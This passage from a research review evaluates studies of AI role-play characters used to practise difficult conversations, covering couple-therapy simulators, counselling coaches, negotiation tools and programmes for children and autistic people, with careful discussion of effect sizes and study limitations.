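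After each message from the therapist, a controller program reads the latest exchange, decides which stage the session has reached, and gives both characters instructions for that stage. If a character says something like "you always" while the problem is coming up or escalating, the two argue with each other for several turns unless the therapist interrupts. Rehearsal uses a similar but simpler method, choosing a conflict strategy before each line.

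Twenty-one licensed therapists with 5 to 48 years of experience spent 15 minutes with this couple and 15 minutes with a baseline version, without knowing which was which. They rated the staged couple 4.16 out of 5 for overall realism and the baseline 2.71. The gap was especially wide when the couple raised problems, escalated and calmed down. One therapist said the two "came in and started fighting, just as they do at home".

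An AI judge rated the staged characters as keeping to their demanding or withdrawing roles in 70.7% of turns, compared with 4.9% for the baseline characters. The baseline figure means little, because those characters had received only a name and a scenario, with no instructions about who should demand and who should withdraw. The therapists' ratings are better evidence, although they too are based on comparing a detailed design with a very basic one. The staged couple contradicted earlier statements slightly more often than the baseline couple.

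In a pilot, the couple sometimes quarrelled for so long that therapists never reached the later stages. The researchers therefore set the controller to start calming the couple after the therapist had tried twice to steer the conversation. If a clumsy attempt counts as much as a skilful one, this rule could wrongly teach trainees that the second try always works.

### Which failings persist

The repairs reduce these problems without removing them, and the problems are not confined to old models.

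| Failing | Models tested | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation too easy | GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 | No remedy tested |
| Role fades over a conversation | GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen 3.6 | Corrections aimed at specific behaviour |
| Bad approaches succeed | GPT-5.2 | Disclosure in stages |
| Resistance at the wrong moments | GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2, GLM-4.6 | Training on motives for resisting |
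| Too little variety between people | 17 models, including GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Profiles of real people |

Stronger models released since then may play characters better, but *The Average Patient* found that larger models and step-by-step reasoning reduced the lack of variety without eliminating it. Most of the remedies also need additional software, which an improvised role-play in a general chatbot lacks.

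### Simulated teenagers and stereotypes

There is little evidence on how realistically AI plays younger characters, and most of it comes from tools built for other purposes. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) cites interviews with teachers who had tutored simulated students. The teachers found that the students lacked emotional responsiveness and that their language was uniformly too complex. A review, *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (2025), likewise concludes that models have difficulty reproducing real learners' emotions, misconceptions and memory.

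In *LLM-Based Multi-Agent System for Simulating and Analyzing Marketing and Consumer Behavior* (2025), a simulated 7-year-old asked for coffee when tired. The researchers suspect that the training data come mostly from internet users aged about 18 to 45. If so, Leo may reason like an adult even when he sounds young.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) uses simulated children to test other AI systems. Its instructions for characters aged 12 to 14 specify identity formation, anxiety and "text-speak", and those for ages 15 to 17 specify autonomy, scepticism and casual syntax. In one example, someone asks the older character for help with fractions. It complains in lower case, as a teenager might, that climate change and the ethics of AI matter more, but then sounds like an AI assistant when it says that it is "happy to assist".

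No study appears to have directly compared a simulated teacher or boss with real ones. The ratings described here came from adults or AI models, not adolescents, although Elbaum and colleagues did ask younger children about Lilo's characters. An experienced therapist can tell whether a simulated client gives in too easily, but it takes other 15-year-olds to judge whether a simulated 15-year-old sounds right when a friend has let him down.

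Flattened characters become a bigger problem when they represent a group. Rizzi and colleagues warn that simulated populations may misrepresent the people they stand for. Several researchers who tried out interviews with AI characters in Zhang and colleagues' study also worried about stereotypes. One, who studies people who are deaf or hard of hearing, said the characters' language was too advanced, which left no chance to practise rephrasing and clearing up misunderstandings. Another asked for a hesitant interviewee, and the character began every answer with "um".

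The character description can itself be a stereotype. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) uses an existing collection of personas that includes a Hispanic school principal committed to promoting science and technology education among minority students. This description bases the principal's concerns on ethnicity. None of these studies measured stereotyping by gender, although the couple simulator uses names that suit either sex, which avoids casting the wife as the nagging partner by default.

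The study of the student with ADHD raises a harder problem, because the researchers built the character from a description of symptoms and judged it to be in role as long as those symptoms were visible. By that measure, the best simulated student is always distractible. Real teenagers with ADHD also joke, hold grudges and have good days. If the scenario gave Leo the diagnosis, a tool that kept steering him back to his symptoms would teach Dana to respond to those symptoms rather than to Leo as a whole person.

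## Experiments with adults: does practice improve what people do?

People may learn something even from an imperfect character. To test this, researchers have let people practise and then scored how they handled a new conversation. The main experiments all studied adults, and in most of them the new conversation was with another AI character. The exception is Rehearsal, whose participants finished by arguing with a real person.

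### A live argument after training

Rehearsal (Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) teaches a theory of disputes called interests–rights–power. People argue from *power* when they threaten or accuse, from *rights* when they appeal to a rule or to fairness, and from *interests* when they discuss what each side needs. According to the theory, threats tend to provoke more threats, and disputes that stay on power and rights rarely end well. Dana's first message, that Leo is a cheat and everyone knows it, would count as power. The full scheme has eight moves, including making a proposal, which is cooperative, and stating facts, which is neutral.

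Rehearsal works through four steps each turn:

1. The model, GPT-4, reads the scenario and the conversation so far, and decides which of the eight moves the user has just made.
2. It predicts which move the character would make next, such as a threat.
3. It writes a line that makes this move.
4. It rates the reply from 1 (the conflict will probably get worse) to 5 (it probably won't). The model sees this rating on later turns, which helps to stop the character's mood from swinging wildly.

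Every conversation starts at 1, so the character begins angry. The model also rewrites the user's message using other moves. For example, it could turn Dana's accusation into a question about why Leo used her section, and then show how he might reply.

To see whether all these steps were necessary, two of the researchers compared replies from four versions of the system without knowing which version had written each reply. With a simple prompt to act out a conflict, the character started offering solutions even if the user had offered none. In a version with ratings but no choice of move, the character stayed angry whatever the user did. The full version did best, but its advantage appeared only later in conversations, and the simple prompt did about as well in the first three turns. A designer who tests a character with two or three messages could therefore miss the problem.

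For the trial, Shaikh and colleagues recruited 40 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Everyone received a four-minute video lecture on the theory and a written summary of the moves. Half of them, chosen at random, could also practise with Rehearsal in three scenarios. Training lasted 25 minutes at most. Each participant then had a text conversation with one of the researchers, who played the other side in an unfamiliar dispute. Participants knew they were talking to a person. The researcher did not know who had practised, and followed a set approach of starting with a hostile message, retaliating against hostility, and giving way once the participant had cooperated repeatedly.

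Over ten messages, participants who had practised appealed to interests 3.0 times on average, compared with 1.5 times in the lecture-only group. They also made more proposals (2.9 compared with 1.5) and used power less often (1.0 times compared with 2.9). Shaikh and colleagues summarise this as a doubling of cooperative strategies and a 67% reduction in competitive ones. Both figures are differences between the two groups after training, because nobody had a live argument beforehand.

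Practice made less difference to what people knew. In a quiz on identifying the moves, those who had practised scored 13.8 out of 20 and the others 11.3, a gap that could be due to chance. One participant who had only the lecture said that the strategies were easy to read about but "a lot harder to implement and stick to".

After the live argument, both groups rated themselves as less cooperative in conflicts than they had before training. Those who had practised reported more forcing (pushing to get their own way) than the lecture group, although they had made fewer threats. Shaikh and colleagues suspect that training helped people notice their own faults. An unpleasant argument may also have affected their answers. Anyone relying only on this questionnaire would have concluded that practice made people worse at handling conflict.

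This is the most direct evidence on whether Dana would do better after practising than after reading a page of advice. These adults did, at least straight after training. The published statistics imply effect sizes of about 1.2 for interests and 0.7 for power, but effects this large in a group of 40 often shrink in bigger studies. The evidence for fewer threats is weaker than the evidence for more cooperation. Shaikh and colleagues compared eight kinds of move, and with that many comparisons, a difference like the one in threats appears by chance fairly often.

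The test also favoured people who had practised with Rehearsal, because the researcher rewarded the moves it teaches and members of the team counted those same moves afterwards. A real Ms Harris would not follow that script, and Dana would care what she thought. Nobody checked whether the improvement lasted even a week. Some people learned the theory but did not want to use it. Two participants who had practised appealed to interests only once in the live argument, and one of them explained that the other person had been rude and did not deserve to win.

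Shaikh and colleagues add that the theory assumes good faith on both sides, and that some conflicts are too dangerous to practise resolving. This matters for teenagers because a girl whose boyfriend threatens her needs help getting away from him more than she needs a better proposal for resolving the conflict.

### Practice with and without feedback

People using Rehearsal practised with a character and received coaching at the same time, so its trial cannot show which of the two helped. Louie, Shah and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* They tested a version of CARE that adds simulated patients to the coaching.

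GPT-4o plays the patients, following rules that experienced counsellors helped to write, such as reacting to encouragement with hesitation. According to Stanford HAI's *Using LLMs To Improve Workplace Social Skills* (2026), the software checks every reply against these rules and rewrites any that break them. The coach is a smaller model trained on comments by therapy supervisors. It points out strengths and weaknesses in each message, explains them and suggests other wording, but only after the learner has sent the message.

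The 94 participants had some background in a field such as psychology, social work or nursing, and less than a year of counselling experience. Their median age was 29. Each took part in a 75-minute session with three text conversations:

1. A ten-minute test with a man who was lonely over the holidays.
2. Twenty minutes of practice with a veteran who wanted to see his children again. Half the participants, chosen at random, could read the coach's feedback during this conversation.
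3. Another ten-minute test, with a young adult who had low self-esteem and family problems.

Software then estimated what share of each participant's messages showed a given skill, and the researchers compared the first test with the last.

| Share of messages with... | Change after practice alone | Change after practice with feedback | Gap between groups (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 points | +5.4 points | 0.72 |
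| Good reflections (restating what the patient said) | +1.4 | +3.7 | 0.20 |
| Good questions | +2.4 | +6.6 | 0.22 |
| Poor suggestions | −5.9 | −5.5 | 0.02 |

The figures in the right-hand column are the proper test of feedback, and only the first is too large to attribute to chance. Empathy fell by about half a standard deviation without feedback (d = −0.52) and rose slightly with it, though the rise on its own could be due to chance. Stanford HAI's statement that the feedback group "showed increased empathy" is therefore a little too strong. The trial gives stronger evidence that feedback prevented a decline.

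Louie and colleagues attribute the decline to how the patients reacted. The patients were instructed to resist advice, so participants in both groups learned to give less advice. But the patients responded in much the same way whether or not a participant showed empathy, so people without a coach had little reason to keep showing it. The simulated smokers had a similar fault, because they agreed with every counsellor, good or bad. If Leo's anger never softens when Dana admits that she sent him the file, she may learn that admitting it is pointless.

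The researchers also suggest that the third patient talked less about feelings, which led participants to ask for information instead of offering sympathy. Both groups met this patient, so this could explain part of the decline in the practice-only group, but not the gap between the groups. The trial also had no group that went without AI. It therefore provides good evidence that feedback helped, but much weaker evidence that practising without feedback makes people less empathetic.

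Participants' comments on their own performance fit the researchers' account. After the last conversation, 48% of the practice-only group said they had used suggestions well, compared with 14% of the feedback group. One participant kept offering solutions because "I do not want to leave them with nothing". Others rephrased the same solution several times to persuade the patient. Among participants with a coach, those who saw more examples of strong empathy during practice also showed more of it afterwards, but the same did not hold for questions or reflections.

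The practice-only group's confidence in its listening skills rose by 0.36 points on a scale from 0 to 7, even as its empathy declined. The feedback group's confidence rose by 0.13 points, although the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Louie and colleagues also ranked all participants by confidence and by performance. Those who practised without feedback went from underrating their listening skills by 11.6 percentile points to overrating them by 5.7. In the feedback group, the gap between confidence and performance hardly changed, so feedback did not make participants' confidence more accurate.

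The weakest quarter of participants overrated themselves the most. This is partly a statistical effect, since a person who has one bad conversation falls into the bottom quarter without becoming less confident. Even so, the trial gives reason to be cautious about what one of the researchers told Stanford HAI, that practice builds confidence and feedback builds competence. If practice alone gives Dana only confidence, she may walk into Ms Harris's classroom more sure of herself but no better prepared.

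The feedback also had drawbacks. The coach criticised six of one participant's seven messages, and the participant felt that nothing would satisfy it. Other participants noticed that the coach contradicted itself, which matters more when learners believe mistaken advice. The scoring software was also imperfect, and the researchers had tuned it partly on transcripts from the same trial.

### A coach against a 92-second lesson

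The largest experiment gives a clearer estimate of how much feedback adds. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, built a website called Lend an Ear, where people try to comfort an AI character. The character might have lost a job or missed a promotion, or might have a parent with cancer. The 968 participants were US adults aged 18 to 86, with an average age of 46. Each had three four-minute text conversations with different characters.

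The researchers randomly divided them into four groups. The first received no feedback between conversations. The second watched two videos by a communication expert, 92 seconds in total. The third received comments from an AI coach and could ask it questions. The fourth had both the videos and the coach.

A language model scored the conversations on three helpful habits (encouraging the other person to say more, validating their feelings and showing understanding) and three unhelpful ones (giving unsolicited advice, turning the conversation to oneself and dismissing feelings). Kumar and colleagues then counted how many people's scores improved by more than ordinary fluctuation could explain.

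| Group | Reliably improved | Reliably declined | Average gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 2.9% | 1.6% | Comparison group |
| Videos | 9.0% | 1.6% | 0.55 |
| AI coach | 21.6% | 0.4% | 0.98 |
| Videos and AI coach | 26.3% | 0.4% | 1.26 |

The figure for the group without feedback is low partly because the researchers used that group's fluctuations to set the threshold. The average gains are therefore a better guide, and they are large. Even so, nearly four in five people with an AI coach did not improve reliably.

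A minute and a half of video instruction did surprisingly well, producing more than half the average gain of the AI coach and reducing unasked-for advice by almost as much. Combining the videos with the coach gave the best results, although the combination did not beat the coach alone on every habit. Teachers who cannot get a good practice tool could begin with a short lesson on what to avoid.

Coaching seldom led people to recite stock phrases. Participants reused one of the coach's full suggested sentences in only 1.3% of the conversations in the coach-only group. Shorter fragments such as "it sounds like" were much more common. Participants' messages became only slightly more similar to one another after coaching. When AI models took the role of comforter, their replies were much more alike than the participants' messages.

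The scoring raises a bigger doubt, because the same model, GPT-4o, played the characters, coached the participants and scored the results, using the same six habits for coaching and scoring. Participants may simply have learned what this model scores highly. To check, Kumar and colleagues asked 150 other people to read pairs of conversations and choose the one that would make the person in trouble feel more heard. When the model's scores differed by one point, readers chose the higher-scoring conversation 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They chose it 73% of the time when the difference was five points and 93% when it was ten.

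So the scores measure something people value, but the coach raised them by only about three points on average. Kumar and colleagues estimate that readers would prefer the coached conversation about two thirds of the time, although their figures for one-point and five-point differences suggest a rate nearer 60%. The readers were also outsiders to the conversations, and no real person received the comfort.

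People's opinions of their own performance were a very poor guide to how well they did. After 87% of conversations, participants said that they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but the model rated them as having done so effectively in only 9%. A strict judge might explain this gap, but not why people who rated themselves highly did hardly any better than people who didn't. People who described themselves as empathetic in general did no better either. If teenagers are similar, asking Dana how the practice went will reveal little about whether she has improved.

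### A handbook against a simulated boss

Duddu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?*, compared their practice tool, Trucey, with written advice. Trucey helps employees prepare to ask a boss for a raise, a promotion or time off. The user first answers questions about the boss's personality. Trucey then gives advice a little at a time and plays the boss, whom the designers made resistant.

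The researchers randomly assigned 267 adults who had worked in the United States to prepare with Trucey (134 people), ordinary ChatGPT (66) or a handbook with the same negotiation advice as Trucey (67). Everyone filled in questionnaires before and after preparing, but nobody actually negotiated.

Psychological empowerment, which covers feelings such as competence and having an impact at work, rose most with the handbook. Scores rose by 0.26 points with the handbook and 0.04 with Trucey, a small to medium difference (d = −0.40 for Trucey). People also found the handbook easier to use than Trucey. Willingness to start a negotiation rose by similar amounts in all three groups.

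Trucey's best result was on fear of negotiating, which fell by 0.19 points on a five-point scale. It fell by 0.10 with the handbook and rose by 0.14 with ChatGPT. This is weak evidence that Trucey reduces fear, although Duddu and colleagues present it as support for that claim. The difference from the handbook was negligible, and the difference from ChatGPT (d = −0.27) was not statistically significant.

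The researchers also interviewed 15 people, most of whom had tried all three kinds of preparation. Many liked having all the advice in front of them, so that they could skim it and return to the parts they needed, whereas the AI tools supplied it in pieces. Some valued rehearsing an uncomfortable conversation with Trucey. A sensible tool for Dana might therefore give her a page of advice to keep and use the character only for rehearsal, which reading cannot provide.

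The results do not show that a handbook produces better negotiators. In the Rehearsal trial, participants who had only the lecture and the summary tended to feel prepared until the live argument began. Reading may have given Duddu and colleagues' participants the same untested confidence, or the handbook may really have prepared them better. Only an actual negotiation could have shown which explanation was right.

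### Smaller trials and a graduate class

Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found no benefit from AI feedback in their trial of *FaciliTrain*, but the trial was tiny. FaciliTrain teaches people to lead group discussions. Learners listen to three AI characters talking, respond aloud as the leader, and practise techniques such as inviting a quiet person to speak or connecting what two people have said. Of the twelve adults from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who took part, six received AI feedback and six reflected on their performance by themselves.

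Both groups then led a new discussion about immigration with AI characters. Their accuracy in using the techniques, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.63 with feedback and 0.64 without. With six people in each group, only a very large difference would have been detectable, so Jiang and colleagues are right to call the result inconclusive.

Feedback seemed to make people less comfortable. Self-rated comfort fell by 0.67 points in the feedback group and rose by 0.33 in the other group, but the feedback group started out much more comfortable, so its scores had more room to fall. Nearly everyone still wanted feedback, and one person asked what practice would mean without it. Even a strong preference for feedback is weak evidence that it works, as the accuracy scores illustrate.

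In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026) tested a spoken version of CARE in a real course. Over five weeks, 25 graduate students of psychotherapy held 171 practice conversations with simulated patients. After each one, software randomly chose what kind of review the student would do. A micro-randomised trial repeatedly randomises the same people in this way, so even a small class yields many comparisons.

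The reviews differed in whether students received AI feedback and in whether they reflected on particular lines or on the whole conversation. In the version with feedback on particular lines, a student saw her own reply next to the AI's alternative. She then wrote what she had intended, how the patient had reacted and what she would now say.

Students found this version the most useful, rating it 5.9 out of 7, compared with 4.6 for reflecting on the whole conversation without feedback. Of the 17 replies they reviewed this way, they kept their own wording in two, combined it with the AI's in ten, and accepted the AI's version word for word in five. Designers who worry about overreliance might borrow this exercise, since it requires learners to compare and rewrite instead of just reading a correction.

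But the highest-rated review did not lead to better practice. In the next conversation, students used fewer strong questions than after the basic review. The researchers suggest that students may have been trying techniques that the scoring software does not recognise, which is plausible because the course had moved beyond basic listening skills. The result could also be due to chance, because the trial compared several reviews on four skills. Either way, a high usefulness rating does not show that students had learned more. The ratings also cover only 91 of the 171 conversations.

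In *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment*, Hasan, Epstein and colleagues (2026) tested SOPHIE 2.0, a tool for practising medical conversations, with 59 clinicians and students. Participants talked with two AI patients and received feedback. Their average scores rose from 0.40 in the first conversation to 0.47 in the second. Everyone received the same training, so there was no comparison group, and Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that the rise may reflect familiarity with the software or an easier second scenario. They also report that SOPHIE improved communication about serious illness in an earlier randomised trial. That trial covered a single scenario, and people trained to play patients helped to rate the results.

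### What the character itself adds

CARE, Lend an Ear, FaciliTrain and the graduate class all had everyone practise with AI characters and varied the feedback or review. They therefore test the effect of the coach much better than the effect of the character, because none of them gave another group the same coaching on a different exercise, such as a written reply to an imaginary friend. Rehearsal shows that a character and a coach together can add to the benefit of a lecture, but its practice group may also have spent longer training.

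A better trial for Dana's purposes would have three groups. One would get a page of advice, another advice and feedback on written answers, and the third would practise with a character and get the same feedback. All three would spend the same time preparing and then talk to a real person. If the third group did no better than the second, schools could skip the simulated teacher and give students feedback on what they plan to say.

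The results so far are more worrying for improvised practice than for purpose-built tools. A teenager who improvises with a general chatbot is much like the groups that practised without feedback. In Lend an Ear, few people in that group improved, and in CARE the group's confidence grew while its empathy fell. She could ask the chatbot for feedback afterwards, but whether it helps would depend on its accuracy. The adult experiments used older models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so current models may be better coaches than these results suggest.

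### Forty thousand managers

Amazon's *Conversation Coach* shows how people use such a tool outside experiments. Over six months, more than 40,000 managers held over 54,000 sessions, mostly to prepare for annual reviews. Use rose to four times its average level in the two weeks before review deadlines. Managers practised for only about a sixth of their conversations, and tended to choose the hard ones. Employees with the lowest performance ratings made up 43% of those whose managers practised, nearly double their usual share.

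Only 22% of managers came back for another session, which looks more like preparation for a particular event than a habit. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes Dana will stop using the tool after her talk with Ms Harris. But some managers may have stayed away because the tool disappointed them, and a work tool for annual reviews gives people little reason to return in the evenings.

Many managers also received very little training. The median session lasted 135 seconds, compared with 20 minutes of practice in CARE. Of the sessions in which a manager began to practise, 36% reached the end of the conversation, and managers asked for feedback in 23% of those finished conversations. Only about one practice session in 12 therefore included feedback, which led to improvement in CARE and Lend an Ear. Students could also miss out on feedback if their school makes it optional.

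Amazon's researchers tried to measure the effect on real employees. Among employees whose performance ratings had fallen, they compared those whose managers had practised to similar employees whose managers had not. Job satisfaction differed by 4.3 percentage points, but the study was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about 13 points. Managers also chose when to practise, so hidden differences between the groups could have distorted the comparison. The researchers say they have not shown that practice improves real conversations.

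### Results by type of outcome

| Outcome | Study | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live conversation with a real person | Rehearsal | 40 adults | More cooperation and fewer threats than after a lecture, immediately after training |
| Conversation with an AI character | CARE | 94 novice counsellors, median age 29 | More empathy with feedback than without it |
| Conversation with an AI character | Lend an Ear | 968 adults, average age 46 | Large average gains from AI coaching, smaller ones from videos |
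| Conversation with an AI character | FaciliTrain | 12 adults | No difference found, but too few people to tell |
| Conversation with an AI character | CARE in a graduate class | 25 graduate students | Fewer strong questions after the review that students rated highest |
| Conversation with an AI character | SOPHIE 2.0 | 59 clinicians and students | Higher scores the second time, with no comparison group |
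| Self-report by the learner | Trucey | 267 adults with work experience | Handbook better for empowerment, weak evidence of less fear with Trucey |
| Self-report by the other person | Conversation Coach | Amazon employees | No reliable difference in job satisfaction |

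## Studies with children and adolescents

Several experiments with adults found gains from coached practice, but a 15-year-old such as Dana may not learn the same way. Studies of younger people mostly involve primary school children or young adults. Noora, the trial closest to Dana's situation, tested participants in conversation with a real person, but all the participants were autistic and many were adults.

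### Advice for a bullied character

FearNot! was an anti-bullying program that schools tried in 2007 and 2008, before large language models existed. It showed children an animated school where some pupils bullied another. After each incident, the child typed advice to the victim and then watched what happened. The designers set up the situations, but the characters improvised within them, and a victim who felt too weak to confront the bully could ignore advice to do so.

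Sapouna, Wolke and colleagues (2010), in *Virtual Learning Intervention to Reduce Bullying Victimization in Primary School*, tested the program with 1,129 children in the UK and Germany, with an average age of 8.9. Classes with good enough computers used it for three half-hour sessions, and the other classes had ordinary lessons. The children reported whether they were being bullied at school. One week after the last session, 50% of the children who had been victims at the start no longer were, compared with 35.5% in the other classes. After four weeks the figures were 54% and 50%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The early gain came entirely from the UK, while in Germany slightly more victims escaped bullying in the classes without the program.

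In *FearNot!*, Vannini, Enz and colleagues (2011) studied bystanders in the same project. They asked children which classmates told bullies to stop. Among German children who had previously stayed out of bullying, 13 became defenders in the weeks after using the program, compared with four in the other classes. In the UK, 15 became defenders after using the program, compared with 22 in the other classes. After the researchers adjusted for age, gender and differences between classes, even the German result fell just short of statistical significance.

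So victims seemed to benefit only in the UK, and bystanders only in Germany. Sapouna and colleagues suggest that the UK children did better because they were older and more used to computers, and because their teachers liked the software more. But those advantages should have helped UK bystanders too. Chance, or some other difference between the classes, explains the pattern at least as well.

Victims who gave advice in more episodes were more likely to escape bullying, while watching more episodes made no difference. This favours active practice, but confident children may have been more likely both to give advice and to escape bullying, and the link did not hold within the UK group alone. The software was also unstable, and children averaged only 52 of the planned 90 minutes. Still, unlike the newer studies of AI characters, the trials tested for changes in children's everyday school lives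 and did so again after several weeks.

### Noora and a conversation with a real person

In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults*, Koegel, Ponder and colleagues tested Noora, a program that is more like a set of flashcards than like Ms Harris. Noora makes a remark, such as "My current job is too stressful". The user marks it as positive, neutral or negative, then types or speaks a reply. GPT-4 judges whether the reply shows empathy and explains why. If the reply falls short, Noora also shows a better one that the researchers wrote in advance. Noora then moves on to an unrelated remark.

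The researchers checked all roughly 330 remarks, some of which a language model had helped to write. They kept the format this narrow so that the model had fewer chances to produce something wrong or harmful and users would not come to treat Noora as a friend.

The trial included 30 autistic people aged 11 to 35 who could hold a conversation but often failed to respond to other people's feelings. Half used Noora for about four weeks, with a target of ten remarks a day, five days a week. The other half waited. Before and after this period, each participant chatted by video for about 20 minutes with a specialist in autism, who worked at least five emotional remarks into the conversation, such as saying they had woken up with a bad headache. In 28 of the 30 final conversations, the specialist did not know whether the participant had used Noora.

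In the group that practised with Noora, the share of remarks that received an empathetic reply rose from 16.7% to 50.9%, compared with a rise from 28.9% to 31.4% in the waiting group. Practising with a machine was followed by a clear change in how people talked to a person. Few of the adult experiments tried to measure such a change.

The size of the gain is less certain. Koegel and colleagues report an effect size of 0.62, but this is a kind of correlation (r), not d. Calculated from the average gains and their spread, d would be about 1.4, which is very large. Calculated from the final scores alone, it would be about 0.6, because the Noora group started 12 points lower. People who do unusually badly on one test tend to score closer to the average on the next, so part of the gain might have appeared without any practice. Each conversation also had so few remarks that one extra good reply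 could raise a person's score by as much as 20 points.

A software fault weakened the comparison further. Noora had shown the first ten people assigned to it some remarks that did not call for empathy. The researchers removed these ten people from the study and recruited ten replacements, whom they matched to the waiting group. Two thirds of the final Noora group therefore joined after the original random assignment. The result is still evidence, but it is weaker than the words "randomized clinical trial" in the paper's title suggest.

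The skill practised in the trial was basic. "Bummer" counted as a good reply to someone who had had a terrible day, while "Uh huh" did not. Dana's task is much harder, since she has to make an accusation, answer an awkward question about the file and keep her temper. Still, the trial helps to explain why practice might work where reading would not. During the exercises, participants correctly identified the feeling behind a remark 93% of the time, but they had trouble finding something to say.

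Noora's marking was fairly good but strict. Two human raters agreed with its verdicts on 85% of a sample of 300 replies. In one disagreement, Noora said it had been feeling stressed and a participant answered, "Sorry to hear that. Me too." The raters accepted this, but Noora marked it wrong for turning attention to the participant. Many teenagers would say that to a friend, who might be glad to hear it.

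Koegel and colleagues give one result for all participants, whose average age was about 18, so it is unclear how much the youngest gained. About a third of the people who used Noora improved only slightly. The researchers offered a few of those who had gained little or nothing another four weeks with it, and all of them improved further. The trial did not test whether gains lasted once people stopped practising. Answers to a questionnaire about confidence were mixed. The comparison group did nothing, so a daily worksheet might have worked as well as the AI.

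*Stanford scientists’ AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show* (Dolan, 2026) describes a second study, in which three autistic hospital interns aged 19 to 22 practised with Noora before or after their shifts three days a week. During the working day, job coaches made remarks to them about things like a mistake at work or feeling overwhelmed. The interns started using Noora at different times, so the researchers could check whether each one improved only after starting.

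All three participants improved. The first went from responding with empathy about half the time to doing so 75–100% of the time. The second rose from an average of 29% to consistently high scores. The third improved after he switched from typing his replies to speaking them, and eventually reached 90%. Three people are too few to show how well Noora would work for others, and the job coaches who made the remarks also recorded the replies, so the scoring may have been generous. Still, the test took place at work, in ordinary conversation. It did not cover job interviews or harder conversations with a boss, such as asking for time off or disputing a criticism.

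### Lilo and the birthday party

Noora's users answered one remark at a time, whereas in Lilo, Elbaum and colleagues put children aged 9 to 11 into a quarrel that was already under way. Sagi is refusing to invite his friend Reut to his birthday party because it is for boys only, and Reut is hurt. The child joins a chat that looks like WhatsApp and tries to help. A mentor, also called Lilo, comments with a coloured signal. The mentor uses red to tell the child to stop and reread their message, yellow to ask them to consider the other side, and green to praise a constructive message.

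The mentor does not decide when to speak. That is the job of a separate AI agent, which the designers call the orchestrator and which the child never sees. Each time the child writes something, the orchestrator reads the recent conversation and makes three decisions:

- which of the characters should answer
- how stubborn Sagi and Reut should be, on a scale with four levels
- whether the mentor should comment, and in which colour

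Sagi starts the quarrel at the highest level of stubbornness. The orchestrator lowers the level by one after two or three constructive messages in a row, but aggressive messages do not change it. A child therefore cannot win Sagi over by insulting him, whereas the pushy counsellor could win over the ordinary simulated smokers.

The orchestrator also blocks abuse. "Not everyone needs to be invited to everything" gets a red signal but still reaches Sagi and Reut, while "You're so annoying, everyone thinks so" does not. The child sees the blocked message on a red background, and the conversation continues as if nobody had written it. This is a reasonable protection for 9-year-olds, but they never find out how Reut would have taken the insult. In interviews afterwards, the children said that people write hurtful things on phones partly because they cannot see the other person's reaction.

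In an average session of 18 minutes, a child sent ten messages and received about seven comments from the mentor, of which 46% were green, 39% yellow and 15% red. Most children liked this feedback, though one boy found it "kind of annoying" that the mentor kept telling him to pay attention to other things. Elbaum and colleagues counted the comments of each colour but did not test whether the colours were right for the children's messages.

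Twenty-eight children took part, and 26 gave complete answers to a questionnaire before and after their session.

| Question (scale from 1 to 7) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Able to cope when someone is unpleasant to them | 4.85 | 5.77 |
| Able to respond when someone is unpleasant to another child | 4.58 | 5.38 |
| Difficulty of spotting unpleasant behaviour (lower means easier) | 2.50 | 2.23 |

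The two increases in self-efficacy are unlikely to be due to chance, but the change in spotting unpleasant behaviour could be. The children chose much the same responses to an insult as before, mainly sorting it out in private or getting help, so they became more confident about plans they already had. That could be useful if a lack of confidence had kept them from acting, but the study did not observe how they treated anyone afterwards.

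The study also had no control group. The researcher who ran each session read these questions aloud and wrote down the answers, so some children may have answered to please the researcher. Elbaum and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that an hour spent thinking about WhatsApp quarrels might have had the same effect without any AI. They also cite a trial of IMBUE, a practice tool for adults, in which gains in skill carried over to new situations but gains in self-efficacy did not. The children's new confidence may therefore not extend beyond arguments about birthday parties. The CARE trial also showed that greater confidence is not good evidence of skill.

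Lilo offers children's own opinions of simulated children, which the tests with therapists and lawyers could not. In the 17 interviews the researchers analysed, most children thought that Sagi and Reut sounded real, often because they argued so much. Among those who doubted it, one girl said "they don't talk like people, you can tell it's AI", and a boy found the characters too stubborn because he can usually persuade his real friends. Another boy said that boys and girls in his class are not really friends, so the quarrel would not have happened there.

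One girl used the word "empathetic" in the chat, and Sagi and Reut let it pass. She said real children would have told her that it sounded grown-up. This points to a risk for any tool with a coach. The coach encourages careful, considerate language, and if the simulated classmates accept it without comment, a child may learn to talk in a way that gets her teased at school. Dana could have the same trouble with Leo if she talks to him like a counsellor.

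Some children wanted to use Lilo for more than practice. One girl said she would want to talk things through with Lilo if she was still angry after an argument with a friend. Two asked for more direct help, such as ready-made sentences to send. Elbaum and colleagues chose not to build this. Bad advice during a real quarrel can do harm, unlike a mistake in a made-up one. They recommend keeping practice and live advice in separate systems, although children with a general chatbot on their phones already have both in one place.

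### Noticing that something is wrong

The children in the Lilo study knew from the start that there was a quarrel and that they should help. A simulation for adults aged 18 to 34 showed how much this knowledge matters. In *Attention*, Yang, Jia and colleagues (2026) built an imitation of Instagram in which AI characters played bullies, victims and onlookers. In a single laboratory session, 34 people used it and could comment publicly, send private messages or do nothing.

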